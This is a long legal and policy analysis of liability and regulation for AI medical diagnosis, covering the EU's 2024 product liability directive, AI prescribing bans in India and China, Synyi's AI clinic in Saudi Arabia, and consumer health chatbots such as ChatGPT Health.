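Remote AI diagnosis makes both fault claims and product claims harder. A fault claim needs a human decision to criticise, but a person may have only signed off the diagnosis in a hurry, or no human may have been involved. A product claim needs a defect, but a system that is right 95% of the time fails one patient in twenty even when it performs exactly as its maker promised. Most of the evidence is on the servers of companies the patient has never dealt with. Product claims were already rare in Europe. Wei and colleagues cite a study that found only 547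 litigated cases in 25 member states from 2000 to 2016. Only 8% of the countries in the WHO survey had liability standards for AI in health.

### What the directive changes

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) replaces the 1985 product liability rules. It lists software as a product, and its preamble extends this to AI systems used through the cloud. Information is not a product, so the rules do not cover the content of an e-book. A developer's argument that the message "your mole is harmless" is also information would look weak, because the preamble recognises that software can cause damage through its execution, and the message exists only because the software ran. The directive also excludes services as such, which matters for clinics.

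The patient can sue several kinds of company:

- the manufacturer, which includes a company that puts its own name on somebody else's product;
- the maker of a defective component, such as the general language model inside a diagnostic app;
- the importer and the authorised representative, if the manufacturer is outside the EU;
- anyone who substantially modifies the product outside the manufacturer's control and then supplies it;
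- a distributor that fails to identify a liable company in the EU, or its own supplier, within a month of the patient's request.

A product is defective if it lacks the safety that the public may expect or that the law requires. Courts consider how the maker presents the product, how people will foreseeably use it and whether it can keep learning after release. Warnings cannot make an otherwise defective product safe.

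The patient still has to prove the damage, the defect and the causal link, but the directive makes the defect and the causal link easier to establish in court. Once the patient has presented enough facts to make the claim plausible, the court can order the defendant to disclose relevant evidence, with protection for trade secrets. The court then presumes a defect in three situations:

1. The defendant fails to disclose the evidence.
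2. The patient shows that the product breaches mandatory safety rules meant to prevent this kind of harm.
3. The patient shows that an obvious malfunction caused the harm.

If the product is defective and the harm is typical of that defect, the court also presumes the causal link. If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult even after disclosure, the patient has to show only that a defect, or the causal link, is likely. The defendant can rebut any of these presumptions.

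The defences are narrower for software than for ordinary goods. A manufacturer can normally escape liability by showing that the defect probably arose after the product went on sale, but not if the defect comes from software, an update or a missing safety update within its control. Complying with the law is a defence only if the legal requirement itself caused the defect, so a certificate alone does not protect the manufacturer. The development risk defence applies if nobody could have discovered the defect with the most advanced scientific knowledge available at the time, whatever the manufacturer itself knew.

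### Which software, in which countries

The new rules cover products that companies place on the market or put into service after 8 December 2026, and the old rules still apply to earlier products. A diagnostic service that launched in November 2026 therefore stays under the old rules at first, but a substantial modification makes it a new product. According to the directive's preamble, an update or an AI system's continuous learning can amount to such a modification. A company that replaces the model behind its service could come under the new rules that day.

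Each member state also had to write the directive into national law by 9 December 2026. By late summer only Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania had finished, according to Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026). Twelve states had drafts, seven had taken first steps, and five had made no public progress. *EU Member States Begin Rolling Out New Product Liability Rules* (Freeman, Oberschelp de Meneses and colleagues, 2025), updated in August 2026, names the same three states.

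Germany has since joined them. Its parliament passed the law in the second week of October, according to the press release *Umfassende Modernisierung des Produkthaftungsrechts* (2026). *Neues Produkthaftungsrecht* (Nicolas, 2026) reports that the law covers apps, software and AI systems from 9 December. That makes at least four of the 27 member states. Others may have followed, since the Netherlands and Slovakia had bills in parliament in the summer.

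Austria and Bulgaria were well behind in implementing the directive. Wolf Theiss' *EU Product Liability Directive Tracker 2026* (2026) shows that in late November neither country's parliament had received a bill. A directive binds states rather than companies, so a patient in a country that has not implemented it cannot simply sue a developer under it. Until Austria acts, its patients depend on a 1988 statute that covers movable goods and electricity but does not name software. Bulgaria's draft would apply retroactively if parliament passed it after the deadline.

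The national versions also differ. Finland excludes the development risk defence, while Germany keeps it for most products. Finland and Sweden propose a lower threshold than "excessive difficulties" for the fallback presumption. The directive generally forbids states to adopt stricter or looser rules than its own, so Reed Smith expects that courts may have to decide whether those versions are valid.

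### A changing mole

Suppose a man in Germany uses a mole-checking service that launched in January 2027. He uploads photographs of a mole and writes that it has grown. The AI system classifies the mole as harmless, a clinician at the telemedicine company signs the result, and the man receives it within minutes. Eight months later a dermatologist removes the mole and finds a melanoma that has grown deeper since he uploaded the photographs.

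He would have had melanoma in any case, so his injury is the extra treatment and worse outlook caused by the delay. He has three possible defendants.

| Defendant | Basis of the claim | What he must prove | What helps him |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | Product liability | The software was defective, and the defect caused the added injury | Disclosure and presumptions under the directive |
| Telemedicine company | Contract or fault | The company broke its contract or was careless, and this caused the added injury | Contract law typically presumes fault |
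| Clinician | Fault | A competent clinician would have acted differently, and this would have avoided the added injury | National rules on proof |

#### The developer

The wrong answer does not by itself prove a defect. Wei and colleagues doubt that an algorithm that misses a lesion is defective, because the failure concerns the quality of its performance rather than its safety. The patient has a good reply under the directive, which requires courts to consider whether a product whose purpose is to prevent damage has failed to fulfil that purpose. The preamble gives a smoke alarm as an example, and a service that people use to catch dangerous moles is much like one.

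A court could still decide that the public is entitled to expect only a low rate of misses, not zero. The case would then depend on how the system handles moles like his. The software would look defective if it ignored his statement that the mole had grown, but probably not if it misjudged a photograph that most dermatologists would also have misjudged.

To find out which happened, he can ask for the developer's test results, the version history and the record of his own case. His photographs, the reassuring message and the laboratory report should make his claim plausible enough for a disclosure order. If the developer withholds the files, the court presumes a defect. If the files are too technical to settle the question, he can use the fallback presumption without explaining how the model works. The preamble mentions machine learning and innovative medical devices as sources of the complexity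 this presumption requires.

A breach of safety rules would also help him. The preamble gives the example of a product without the logging functions that the law requires. But the AI Act's logging duty for medical devices does not begin until August 2028, so he would need to find a breach of the device rules instead.

Late diagnosis is a typical result of a missed melanoma, so the court would probably presume the causal link. The developer could rebut this with expert evidence that the cancer had already spread when he took the photographs. It could also ask the court to reduce his compensation if he was partly to blame, for example because he ignored advice to see a doctor if the mole kept growing. It could not reduce its liability to him by pointing out that the clinician should have noticed the mistake. It also could not rely on its terms of service, so a clause like Doctronic's $200 liability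 cap would have no effect on this claim.

#### The telemedicine company

If the telemedicine company brands the software as its own, it counts as the manufacturer, and he can bring the same product claim against it. Otherwise the company is selling a service, and he has to rely on national law.

The company will answer that it bought a certified system and employed qualified clinicians. The claimant's best reply is that it organised the work carelessly. It may have had no rule for sending growing moles to a dermatologist, or expected the clinician to sign off a case every twenty seconds. Staffing records and internal protocols could show this, but the directive's disclosure rules do not apply to a claim for careless organisation.

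#### The clinician

The claim against the clinician can be the simplest, because the patient does not have to understand the AI system. Growth in a mole is a standard warning sign of melanoma, and he had reported it. An expert can testify that a competent clinician would have referred him, regardless of the software's output.

The causal link is harder to prove, and the result depends on the country. As Wei and colleagues explain, German courts presume the link when a practitioner's gross negligence was likely to cause the injury. French and Italian courts can compensate a loss of chance. If the delay cut his chance of survival from 95% to 80%, the court could award him damages for the lost 15 percentage points, even though he would probably have survived either way. In a country without a loss-of-chance rule, a patient who is still alive may get much less.

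If the service had issued the result without a clinician, he would lose this claim. He could still argue that the company was careless to let software decide alone, but the product claim would matter more. Patients in this position most need a defendant that can pay damages. The directive does not require manufacturers to carry insurance, whereas Utah requires companies in its pilots to have malpractice cover for AI or to self-insure. The directive only allows member states to use existing compensation schemes, or create new ones, for victims of insolvent companies.

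### The directive that the Commission withdrew

In 2022 the Commission proposed a separate AI Liability Directive to help people bring fault claims. It would have let courts order disclosure of evidence about high-risk AI systems and, under certain conditions, presume a causal link between a defendant's fault and an AI system's output. The Commission withdrew the proposal in 2025. According to Stanciuc (2026), in *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules*, this was part of its effort to simplify EU law and make the EU more competitive.

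For the man with melanoma, the withdrawal matters in the claims against the company and the clinician. He can sue all three defendants over the same message, but the EU rules on evidence apply only against those he sues over the product. Against the others, national law determines what evidence he can see and what the court will presume. A German patient whose clinician made an ordinary mistake, rather than a grossly negligent one, would have to prove that the mistake caused the harm.

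The European Parliament argued over reviving the proposal in October 2026. Socialist and Green members wanted AI companies to be liable in the same way as makers of other products, and the Green member Kim van Sparrentak compared harmful AI to an exploding phone charger. The product directive already does this for commercial diagnostic apps. Their case is stronger for careless use by clinics and for harm during development, before anyone places the product on the market or puts it into service, because the directive covers neither. In *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?*, the Socialist member Brando Benifei discussed with Jahangir (2026) how difficult it is to assign responsibility along the chain of companies behind an AI system.

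The centre-right MEP Arba Kokalari replied that the AI Act already gives the EU a full rulebook. That answer is inadequate for an injured patient, because the Act does not set out what a patient must prove to get compensation from a careless clinic. It regulates companies, though a breach can help to prove a product claim.

### Do liability rules push clinicians towards the machine?

Wei and colleagues argue that clinicians can protect themselves by agreeing with an AI system that gives no reasons. If the system is right, the clinician who agreed is not liable. If it is wrong, the clinician can argue that the mistake was reasonable because a certified system reached the same conclusion, and may share the blame with the manufacturer or shift it entirely. But a clinician who overrules a system that turns out to be right bears the full liability. They regard this as a new form of defensive medicine,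 in which doctors act to avoid lawsuits rather than to help the patient.

In their model, let *p* be the probability that the system is right, *L* the full liability for a mistake, and *s* the share of it that falls on a clinician who agreed with a wrong system. Agreeing costs the clinician (1 − *p*) × *s* × *L* on average, and disagreeing costs *p* × *L*. Agreeing is therefore cheaper whenever *p* is greater than *s* / (1 + *s*).

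If the clinician bears the whole loss (*s* = 1), the threshold is 50%, and the safest legal choice is the more likely diagnosis. If the clinician bears half, the threshold falls to about 33%, so a clinician who thought the system had a 40% chance of being right would still have a legal reason to agree with it. The authors concede that such an inaccurate system would be unlikely to be certified. But a system that is right 95% of the time overall may have only a 40% chance of being right about a mole that worries the clinician, so the problem could arise in the cases for which the clinic employs a reviewer.

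The new directive might strengthen this incentive. If patients can sue developers more easily, clinicians may expect to bear a smaller share of the loss.

However, the model has a serious weakness, which is that it assigns the same cost to both kinds of mistake. Suppose a missed melanoma leads to €200,000 in damages, of which the clinician bears half, and an unnecessary referral costs the clinician €500 in time and complaints. Even if the system is right about 99% of the moles it calls harmless, agreeing with it costs the clinician an average of €1,000 per mole, while referring the patient costs an average of €495. Fear of liability would push the clinician to overrule the system and refer too many patients. The clinician has a stronger incentive to follow the system when it flags a mole as suspicious, because nobody wants to have dismissed a correct warning.

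The figures here and in the original model are hypothetical and are not evidence of what clinicians do. The model also leaves out time pressure, although agreeing with the system is usually the quickest way to finish a case.

The authors propose a system that explains its conclusions as a colleague would. The clinician could then check the reasoning and would be liable for missing a mistake. In their model, if the system is right 70% of the time and explains itself perfectly, independent checking is worthwhile for any clinician with at least half the diligence of an ideal one. If the explanations are half as good, the clinician needs about 81% of the ideal clinician's diligence.

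This result depends on clinicians catching more errors when the system is more accurate. Automation bias suggests the opposite, because people check less carefully when a machine is nearly always right. A fluent but false explanation could make this worse, and the authors accept that the manufacturer should be responsible for a misleading one. They also expect manufacturers' liability to become residual to some extent once systems explain their outputs. That is doubtful under the directive, because if the software is defective, the clinician's failure to notice does not reduce what the manufacturer owes the patient.

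Changing the order of work has better evidence behind it. Wei and colleagues cite radiology research in which doctors judged most independently when the AI system acted as a second reader, after they had formed their own view. The mole-checking company could show the clinician the photographs and the patient's message first, and reveal the system's answer only after the clinician had recorded an opinion. That record would help a clinician who had examined the case properly. It would also show every time a clinician overruled a system that was right, so the arrangement will work only if courts judge the clinician by what a competent colleague would have concluded from the same photographs.

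## India, China and Saudi Arabia: AI barred from prescribing, and AI exported

European Union law does not directly address whether software may prescribe, so lawyers have to infer the answer from the definition of a health professional and from national medical laws. India and China explicitly ban AI from prescribing in their rules for online care, but let doctors use it as an aid. In April 2025, however, a Shanghai company opened a clinic in Saudi Arabia where an AI system questions patients, diagnoses them and drafts their treatment.

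### India: a ban that binds doctors

Before the COVID-19 pandemic, Indian doctors had no guidelines on telemedicine, and a 2018 judgment of the Bombay High Court had made them unsure whether it was legitimate. The Medical Council of India's *Telemedicine Practice Guidelines* (2020), issued on 25 March, removed much of the doubt. They allow any doctor on a state or national medical register to treat patients anywhere in India by video, phone or text, whereas an American doctor generally needs a licence for each state.

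Paragraph 5.4 bars AI platforms from counseling patients or prescribing medicines for them. AI may help a registered doctor evaluate, diagnose or manage a patient, but the doctor must communicate with the patient and deliver the final prescription or advice directly. A doctor in Delhi could read an AI system's suggestion that the woman with the bladder infection needs an antibiotic and then discuss it with her. A doctor who only clicked to approve a message that the system then sent would probably break the rule.

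The guidelines restrict doctors too, through lists of medicines that resemble Utah's formularies. In a first consultation by phone or text, a doctor may prescribe only common over-the-counter medicines and emergency medicines that the government has named. By video, a doctor may also prescribe from a second list, whose examples for new patients are mostly skin creams and eye and ear drops. Doctors may not prescribe narcotics by telemedicine. They can normally refill metformin, a diabetes drug, only if they have seen the patient in person within the previous six months, whereas Doctronic's system can renew it for a patient the company's doctors have never met.

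This kind of ban sets no standards for the uses it permits. Nobody has to test the system that advises the doctor, tell the patient about it or set a minimum time for checking its suggestions. Doctors must keep the data they use in a consultation, which might include an AI recommendation, though the guidelines do not mention AI recommendations. The main safeguard is the doctor's accountability, because prescribing without at least a provisional diagnosis is professional misconduct.

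The limits of the ban are also unclear. The council defines counselling as specific advice to a patient, such as which foods to avoid or which tests to have next. Paragraph 5.4 does not mention history-taking, triage or telling a patient what illness she probably has. One chatbot might tell the woman only that her symptoms fit a bladder infection, while another might add that she should see a doctor at once if she develops a fever. The second has clearly given specific advice, so the ban could cover the safer message but not the other.

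India's rule is strongest against services that have doctors and may not cover those without any. The section containing paragraph 5.4 covers platforms on which patients consult registered doctors, and its penalty is blacklisting, after which no registered doctor may use the platform. That would close an online clinic, but it would not affect a chatbot company that employs no doctors. The Medical Council of India's *Frequently Asked Questions* (2020) explains that the guidelines belong to the Code of Medical Ethics, which governs the profession.

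The National Medical Commission, which replaced the council in 2020, issued new conduct regulations with their own telemedicine guidelines in August 2023 and suspended them the same month. Device law has also covered software with a medical purpose since 2020, so unlike the ethics code, it can apply to the maker of a diagnostic chatbot. A guidance document by Hirani and other specialists lists cross-border care and liability for AI errors among the subjects that Indian law doesn't adequately cover.

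The 2020 guidelines exclude consultations outside India's jurisdiction, so an Indian doctor who treats a patient in Dubai online cannot rely on them. For the same reason, paragraph 5.4 would probably not stop an Indian company from selling a foreign hospital a system that is not allowed to counsel patients in India.

### China: a stricter ban and a national push for AI

China's main rules on AI telemedicine are in the National Health Commission's *关于印发互联网诊疗监管细则（试行）的通知* (2022), which sets out trial rules for supervising online diagnosis and treatment. Under Article 13, doctors must prove their identity before seeing patients, and AI software may not pose as a doctor or take the doctor's place. Article 21 requires the treating doctor to issue prescriptions personally and forbids the use of AI to generate them automatically.

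The rules also limit what a human doctor may do online. Patients must supply records that show a clear diagnosis. If the doctor finds that this is a first visit or that the patient's condition has changed, Article 18 requires the doctor to stop and send the patient to a physical facility. The woman with a new bladder infection could not get treatment online under these rules, with or without AI.

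Article 21 also prohibits supplying medicine before a prescription exists and compiling prescription statistics for commercial purposes, and Article 24 prohibits tying doctors' pay to drug sales. Given these rules, the AI ban seems intended to stop companies from producing prescriptions on demand as well as to prevent misdiagnosis.

Chinese authorities have better means of enforcement than their Indian counterparts. Clinics must keep medical records for at least 15 years, and recordings and chats for at least three. They must also give a provincial monitoring platform access to their data, including prescriptions, complaints and adverse events. The commission encourages provinces to analyse these data with AI. Chambers' *Digital Healthcare 2026* (2026), a legal guide whose chapter on China comes from the law firm Zhong Lun, reports that provincial authorities have suspended or revoked licences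 after repeated violations. But a doctor's electronic signature shows only who approved a prescription, not whether software wrote it.

Article 21 is ambiguous about drafts. Read literally, its ban covers a prescription that software fills in and a doctor then approves. Zhong Lun's lawyers argue that AI may suggest options and draft text if the licensed doctor makes the final decision and the medical record contains evidence of it. They say official work plans for 2025 and 2026 confirm this. Their reading is probably closer to how hospitals work, but it replaces a clear ban with a judgment about how carefully the doctor reviewed the draft.

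Local authorities have repeated the ban several times. Beijing's health commission included it in a draft rule in August 2023 (Liang, 2023, *Beijing to ban AI-generated online medical prescriptions*), and Hunan province followed in February 2025. *Officials in China's Hunan ban online doctors from using AI prescriptions* (Radio Free Asia, 2025) linked Hunan's announcement to hospitals' rush to adopt DeepSeek, a Chinese language model. Four days earlier, a hospital in Anhui province had said it would use the model to analyse cases and help plan treatment.

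The national rule was already three years old by then, so Hunan mainly added a new way to enforce it. According to the Hunan provincial government's *Hunan Bars Use of AI to Prescribe Medicines* (2025), the notice came from the province's healthcare security administration, which handles public medical insurance. Every electronic prescription must come from a doctor certified under the insurance system and pass through a platform that makes it traceable. An online clinic that depends on insurance payments would find these requirements harder to evade than an occasional inspection.

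Meanwhile, China's National Health Commission and four other authorities set a goal in November 2025 of making AI assistance with diagnosis and treatment basically universal in primary care by 2030, down to village clinics (Xinhua's *Chinese authorities call for broader AI application in health sector* (2025)). Provinces and regions are making their own plans, such as the Xinjiang Health Commission's *自治区鼓励推动“人工智能+医疗卫生”建设应用发展实施方案（2026-2028年）*, which aims to make AI-assisted diagnosis and image reading routine in the region's primary care by 2028.

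The ban and the promotion are consistent on paper, because every document calls the software an assistant. They will be harder to reconcile in places like village clinics, where the person using the software may have too little training to judge its recommendations and so could sign them without really reviewing them. Chambers also describes a rapidly growing set of pilots in which AI-generated avatars of doctors conduct initial consultations. An online service that did this without a doctor actually running the consultation would come close to what Article 13 forbids.

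In June 2026, a cybersecurity standards committee proposed defining the doctor's role more closely. Its draft would require doctors to review and confirm every AI diagnosis and treatment plan, and would let patients refuse AI assistance, according to LexisNexis' *TC260 Seeks Comments on Guidelines for the Security of Artificial Intelligence Applications* (2026). The draft covers healthcare in general, while the 2022 rules cover only online care. It is a practice guide, so even a final version would probably not bind hospitals directly.

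The hospital generally bears the main liability for a mistake and may recover its payout from the maker if the software was defective. But Chambers reports that existing rules do not clearly divide responsibility among the hospital, the doctor, the maker and the platform, and that no court has settled the matter.

China's rules are likely to change further. Beijing began a pilot of online first visits in 2026, and the national authorities have consulted on a revision of the underlying 2018 measures that should clarify the rules for AI-assisted services. Chinese regulators often run pilots before they write formal rules, so the ban on online first visits may loosen sooner than the ban on AI prescriptions.

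### The Synyi clinic in Al-Ahsa

Synyi AI, a Shanghai company backed by the internet group Tencent, runs the Saudi clinic in the eastern region of Al-Ahsa with Almoosa Health Group, a local hospital company. The patient describes symptoms on a tablet to a virtual doctor called Dr Hua, which asks follow-up questions. Human assistants take X-rays, heart tracings and basic laboratory samples. The system then produces a diagnosis and a treatment plan. According to EnterpriseAM, a business news service, a human doctor reviews and signs the plan without seeing the patient, and other doctors stand by for emergencies.

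At the Saudi clinic, a licensed doctor must check the file before any patient gets medicine. The caption in *Inside Saudi Arabia's AI doctor clinic* (Ata) therefore overstates the software's independence when it describes a virtual doctor capable of "independently diagnosing and prescribing treatments". The AI makes a recommendation and a clinician signs it off, as in the first stage of Utah's pilots. Unusually, the software conducts the whole medical interview and the doctor has only the file to go on, so the clinic has much in common with telemedicine even though the patient is in the building.

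At first, the system covered about 30 respiratory conditions, including asthma and sore throats. The Decoder's *A Tencent-backed startup has brought an AI doctor to the clinic* reports plans to extend it to about 50 conditions, including skin and digestive complaints.

The journalist Mathur reports that the AI doctor had an error rate below 0.3% in tests before the trial. The value of that figure depends on which cases the testers chose and what they counted as an error. Zhongshan Daily's *Zhongshan 'AI doctor' practices medicine abroad* (2025) cites a report by the Chinese state news agency that the trial had nearly 100 patients in its first month, and that human doctors who rechecked the cases found no misdiagnoses.

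A hundred patients are too few to support either claim. A system that misdiagnosed 3% of patients would still have about a 5% chance of making no errors in 100 cases, so the trial cannot rule out an error rate ten times the advertised 0.3%. Confirming a rate below 0.3% with the same confidence would take about 1,000 consecutive patients without an error.

The doctors' checks are another weakness. If the doctors were the reviewers who never met the patients, they had only the history Dr Hua had taken, which is also a limitation of Doctronic's figures. Many respiratory infections also clear up on their own, so a wrong diagnosis often goes unnoticed unless someone contacts the patient later.

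It is unclear which permission the clinic relied on. EnterpriseAM described the clinic as a trial without commercial approval. The Canadian outlet Western Standard reported that the Saudi Food and Drug Authority would review the pilot data. It also mentioned the country's healthcare sandbox but did not link the clinic to it. A licensed doctor signs every treatment plan, so the prescriptions may have been lawful under ordinary medical rules, and the regulator's approval may have been needed only to sell the system.

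Synyi hoped to get that approval within 18 months of May 2025, a period that ended in November 2026. It is also unclear whether the authority has granted it and whether the clinic still sees patients.

The authority has approved other medical AI in the meantime. In June 2026 it became the first regulator in the world to authorise a smartphone app that measures heart rate, blood pressure and oxygen saturation through the camera (Saudi Food and Drug Authority's *SFDA Grants Marketing Authorization for AI-Powered Medical App to Measure Vital Signs* (2026)). According to Riyadh Daily's article of the same title, the app went through the authority's sandbox and a special route for innovative devices, as well as a clinical trial in Saudi Arabia. Measuring vital signs is a much narrower task than Dr Hua's, but the case shows that a foreign company, here a Canadian one, can win approval in Saudi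 Arabia before it does anywhere else.

### Why the same service can be unlawful in one country and allowed in another

Suppose Synyi offered the Saudi service online in India or China, with the patient at home and the doctor working only from the file.

| Step | India's 2020 guidelines | China's 2022 rules |
|---|---|---|
| Software questions a new patient | Allowed as support for a registered doctor | A first visit may not continue online |
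| Software proposes a diagnosis and treatment | Allowed as support | Allowed if it helps the doctor and does not take the doctor's place |
| Software writes the prescription and a doctor signs it | The doctor must deliver the prescription directly | Forbidden if read literally, though lawyers accept drafts |
| The doctor never communicates with the patient | Forbidden | Hard to reconcile with the duty to provide care personally |

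The service would fail in both countries, for partly different reasons. China's 2022 rules on online care would not apply in a physical clinic, so the comparison with Al-Ahsa is less direct than headlines about an exported "AI doctor" suggest. But Radio Free Asia reported that the director of a Chinese research institute on AI hospitals told a newspaper in February 2025 that AI may only assist doctors, not replace them.

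China's rules bind medical institutions that provide online care under its licensing system, but they do not apply to Chinese software used abroad. The clinic could therefore open without any Saudi official overriding Chinese law. Saudi law governs Saudi hospitals. Even under the EU's country-of-origin rule, the governing law would depend on where the clinic was established, not where the software came from.

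### Should a country accept what the developer's country forbids?

Synyi argues that its system can make care cheaper and easier to get, and a Saudi health authority may weigh that benefit differently from a Chinese one. China's 2022 rules cover every AI system regardless of performance, as the Illinois ban on AI therapy does, so they are not a finding that Dr Hua is unsafe. They were written partly with drug sales in mind, which may not be a problem at a Saudi hospital group that pays its own doctors to review every plan. A supervised trial abroad can also produce evidence that the home country could use later.

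The first objection is that patients bear the risk while the company collects data that it can use for approval elsewhere. Mathur describes the trial as free. That is fair to people who are helping to test a product, but it also makes the trial most attractive to those who cannot easily pay for a doctor. OECD's *Pioneering AI Clinic in Saudi Arabia Raises Future Safety Concerns* (2025), an AI-generated entry in a database of AI incidents, records no harm so far but lists misdiagnosis and privacy failures as future risks.

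AI developed in China may also be less accurate in Saudi Arabia. Al-Ahsa had a hospital outbreak in 2013 of Middle East respiratory syndrome, a dangerous infection that doctors in China almost never see and that can begin with a fever and a cough. An AI system for respiratory illness developed in China has to detect when a Saudi patient might have it. Patients may also describe symptoms differently in Arabic. Only tests on local patients can settle these questions, and a test on 100 people is unlikely to include even one with a rare infection.

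Chinese authorities can inspect a company in Shanghai, but a foreign regulator relies heavily on the data the company sends. An injured patient suing the company would have the same difficulty getting information, although the patient could probably sue the local hospital group first.

On balance, the Al-Ahsa trial was defensible while a doctor approved every plan, because its patients had more protection than the word "export" suggests. The objections will be stronger if Synyi asks to remove the doctor's approval on the basis of the published figures. The Canadian app is a better precedent for that step, because the Saudi authority required a clinical trial in the country before authorising the app, even though it was a much simpler product.

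### South Africa and countries without guidelines

Other potential buyers have less developed rules. *Mapping the regulatory landscape of AI in healthcare in Africa* (Townsend, Sihlahla and colleagues, 2023) reviewed the law in 12 English-speaking African countries. Only South Africa, Kenya, Zimbabwe and Ghana had professional guidelines or policies on telemedicine, and none of the 12 had legislation specific to AI. Companies had already launched AI triage services in Rwanda and Tanzania, neither of which had such guidelines. The review covered only countries that had hosted a particular health research programme, so its results do not represent the whole continent, and some governments may have acted since. A country without AI legislation or telemedicine guidelines would have few standards of its own for judging a system like Dr Hua.

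South Africa's guidelines come from the Health Professions Council, which regulates practitioners, and they assume that a registered practitioner provides the care. Unlike India and China, South Africa has no ban aimed at AI, but the result is similar because the guidelines don't provide for software acting alone. Donnelly (2022), in *First Do No Harm*, called the guidelines unduly restrictive and their idea of telemedicine outmoded. She argued that they could discourage technology that would improve access to care, contrary to the government's own digital health strategy.

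Donnelly explains that under South African device law, by contrast, software can count as a medical device even when no practitioner is involved, as home blood pressure monitors already do. A foreign company could therefore conceivably register a program that diagnoses patients directly, and the Health Professions Council would have authority only over practitioners who used it. The device regulator also checks a product only once, against fixed specifications.

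Donnelly is more worried about what happens after an injury, because South African negligence law also requires proof of fault. She suggests considering liability without fault for developers and manufacturers, together with compulsory insurance. Insurance would matter most for patients treated with an imported system, because its maker might have no assets in the country that a court could seize.

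## Health chatbots that say they do not diagnose

The software Donnelly worried about, which advises patients without a practitioner whom a council could discipline, is already in everyday use. More than 300 million people a week ask ChatGPT health questions, according to OpenAI's *Launching Health in ChatGPT* (2026). OpenAI does not present ChatGPT as telemedicine.

Suppose the woman with the bladder infection types her symptoms into a chatbot at midnight. It asks about fever, tells her that a bladder infection is the most likely cause and suggests that she see a doctor within a day or two. No clinician is involved, so a licensing board has no licence holder to investigate. Telemedicine rules mostly bind providers of care, and device law depends largely on a product's intended purpose. The company says the chatbot is intended to provide information, so it may fall outside both. In the United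 States, HIPAA does not usually apply when a patient gives her data directly to a technology company.

A disclaimer protects the company less under licensing law than under device law, because licensing law generally looks at what somebody does. A person who questioned strangers and named their illnesses for a fee could be practising medicine even under a sign reading "information only". Medical boards have little experience applying that reasoning to software, and the company has no licence for them to revoke.

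American consumer protection law still applies to chatbots that say they do not diagnose. *Framing Responsible Design of AI for Mental Well-Being* (Cooper, Guridi et al., 2026) contrasts the FDA's strict regulation of clinical systems with the Federal Trade Commission's lighter supervision of non-clinical tools. According to the paper, Woebot, a therapy chatbot that once operated in more than 120 countries, shut down while seeking FDA approval, partly because the agency had not worked out how to regulate it and partly because competitors built on language models had not sought approval. A company can therefore gain an advantage by promising less, even if its users want the same help.

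### Doctronic's free chat

Doctronic's renewal pilot in Utah has a formulary, escalation rules and monthly reports to the state. The company also runs a chat service that gives people information about conditions they describe. In the proposal attached to its agreement with the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, the company calls this service "private, anonymous, and free" by default. Between September 2023 and the proposal, the service handled more than 14 million chats. Users can go on to a video visit with a doctor for $39.

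The agreement covers renewals and explicitly excludes every other service on the company's website. Its protocol therefore does not require the free chat to verify identity, log each decision or pass difficult cases to a physician. Anonymity protects people who would be embarrassed to ask a doctor, but it also means the company may be unable to reach a user if it later finds that an answer was dangerous.

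Utah's licensing division promised not to enforce certain rules against renewals, but the exclusion also means that this promise does not cover the chat. If the division concluded that the chat amounted to unlicensed practice, the agreement would not prevent it from acting. The end of the pilot's initial term in October 2026 therefore did not change the chat's legal position.

The proposal shows how thin the distinction between giving information and diagnosing can be. It describes the chat as a source of information, then cites the urgent-care study that compared the diagnoses of the company's AI with those of clinicians. The company used its system's diagnostic ability as evidence when it wanted permission to do more, though this does not prove that the free chat gives every user a diagnosis.

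### ChatGPT Health and where people can use it

OpenAI announced ChatGPT Health on 7 January 2026, a separate space in ChatGPT where people could connect medical records and wellness apps. According to OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Health* (2026), it would help them understand test results, prepare for appointments and compare insurance options. The company said the service was "not intended for diagnosis or treatment" and would support care from clinicians without replacing it.

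The first ChatGPT Health users came from a waitlist. OpenAI's *What is ChatGPT Health?* listed all of the company's supported countries as eligible except the United Kingdom, Switzerland and the European Economic Area (the EU plus Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway). Users could connect medical records only in the United States. OpenAI planned to open the service to all users on the web and Apple's mobile devices within weeks.

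The wider launch did not come until 23 July and covered only adults in the United States. OpenAI had also changed the design, because over 70% of early testers' health conversations had taken place outside the dedicated space. ChatGPT can now use connected health data in any conversation if the user permits it. Access was still limited to the United States in November, when Ubergizmo's *OpenAI Expands ChatGPT Health To Mac, Android, And More Platforms* (2026) reported plans for more devices but no date for other countries. OpenAI's current help page, *Health in ChatGPT*, repeats the disclaimer and tells people with urgent symptoms to seek professional help immediately.

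OpenAI's launch announcement gave no reason for leaving out Europe. Axios' *OpenAI's ChatGPT Health tools spark safety debate* (2026) pointed to local regulations that require additional compliance measures, Euronews (2026) to more robust health and data rules, and Notebookcheck's *ChatGPT now reads health data, just not in Germany* to stricter rules on health data. These explanations are plausible because EU law gives health data special protection. Device law may also have been a concern, because software that interprets a patient's own records is harder to present as general information. Neither data law nor device law in Europe explains why the July launch also left out countries far from Europe. The connections to American hospital systems may be part of the reason, though Apple Health data do not depend on them.

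American users get the service first partly because their data has less legal protection. Andrew Crawford of the Center for Democracy and Technology told Axios that each company sets its own rules for health data that HIPAA does not cover. OpenAI promises not to use connected records to train its foundation models or target advertising, and to delete synced data within 30 days of disconnection. It can also change its rules, as it did for permissions. In July, ChatGPT asked permission by default before using connected data. Since September, new connections have followed the user's general setting for plugins, which allows "low-risk actions" unless the user changes it.

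The day before the January announcement, FDA commissioner Marty Makary said the agency would limit regulation of software that supports healthy lifestyles, according to Deccan Chronicle's *OpenAI Launches ChatGPT Health To Connect Medical Records, Wellness Apps*. He had called ChatGPT a product to promote, while warning about major safety concerns.

Europeans can still ask ordinary ChatGPT health questions, as Notebookcheck points out. A German user, for example, can paste in a laboratory report and ask what it means. Withholding the health feature in Europe keeps OpenAI from collecting some health records but does little to stop people there from getting medical advice from the chatbot.

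### Tests of the chatbot and tests of its users

Ramaswamy and colleagues (2026), in *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations*, tested the January product on written cases. They stress that its mistakes can reach patients with no clinician in between, and that the two kinds of mistake are not equally harmful. Sending a healthy person to a doctor wastes time and money, while keeping someone with an emergency at home can be fatal.

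In *CARE-Bench* (2026), a later test of how chatbots direct patients to care, ChatGPT Health recommended too little urgency in 51.6% of the clear emergencies and too much in 64.8% of the cases that people could have managed at home. These figures are alarming, but they come from written cases and from models that OpenAI has since replaced.

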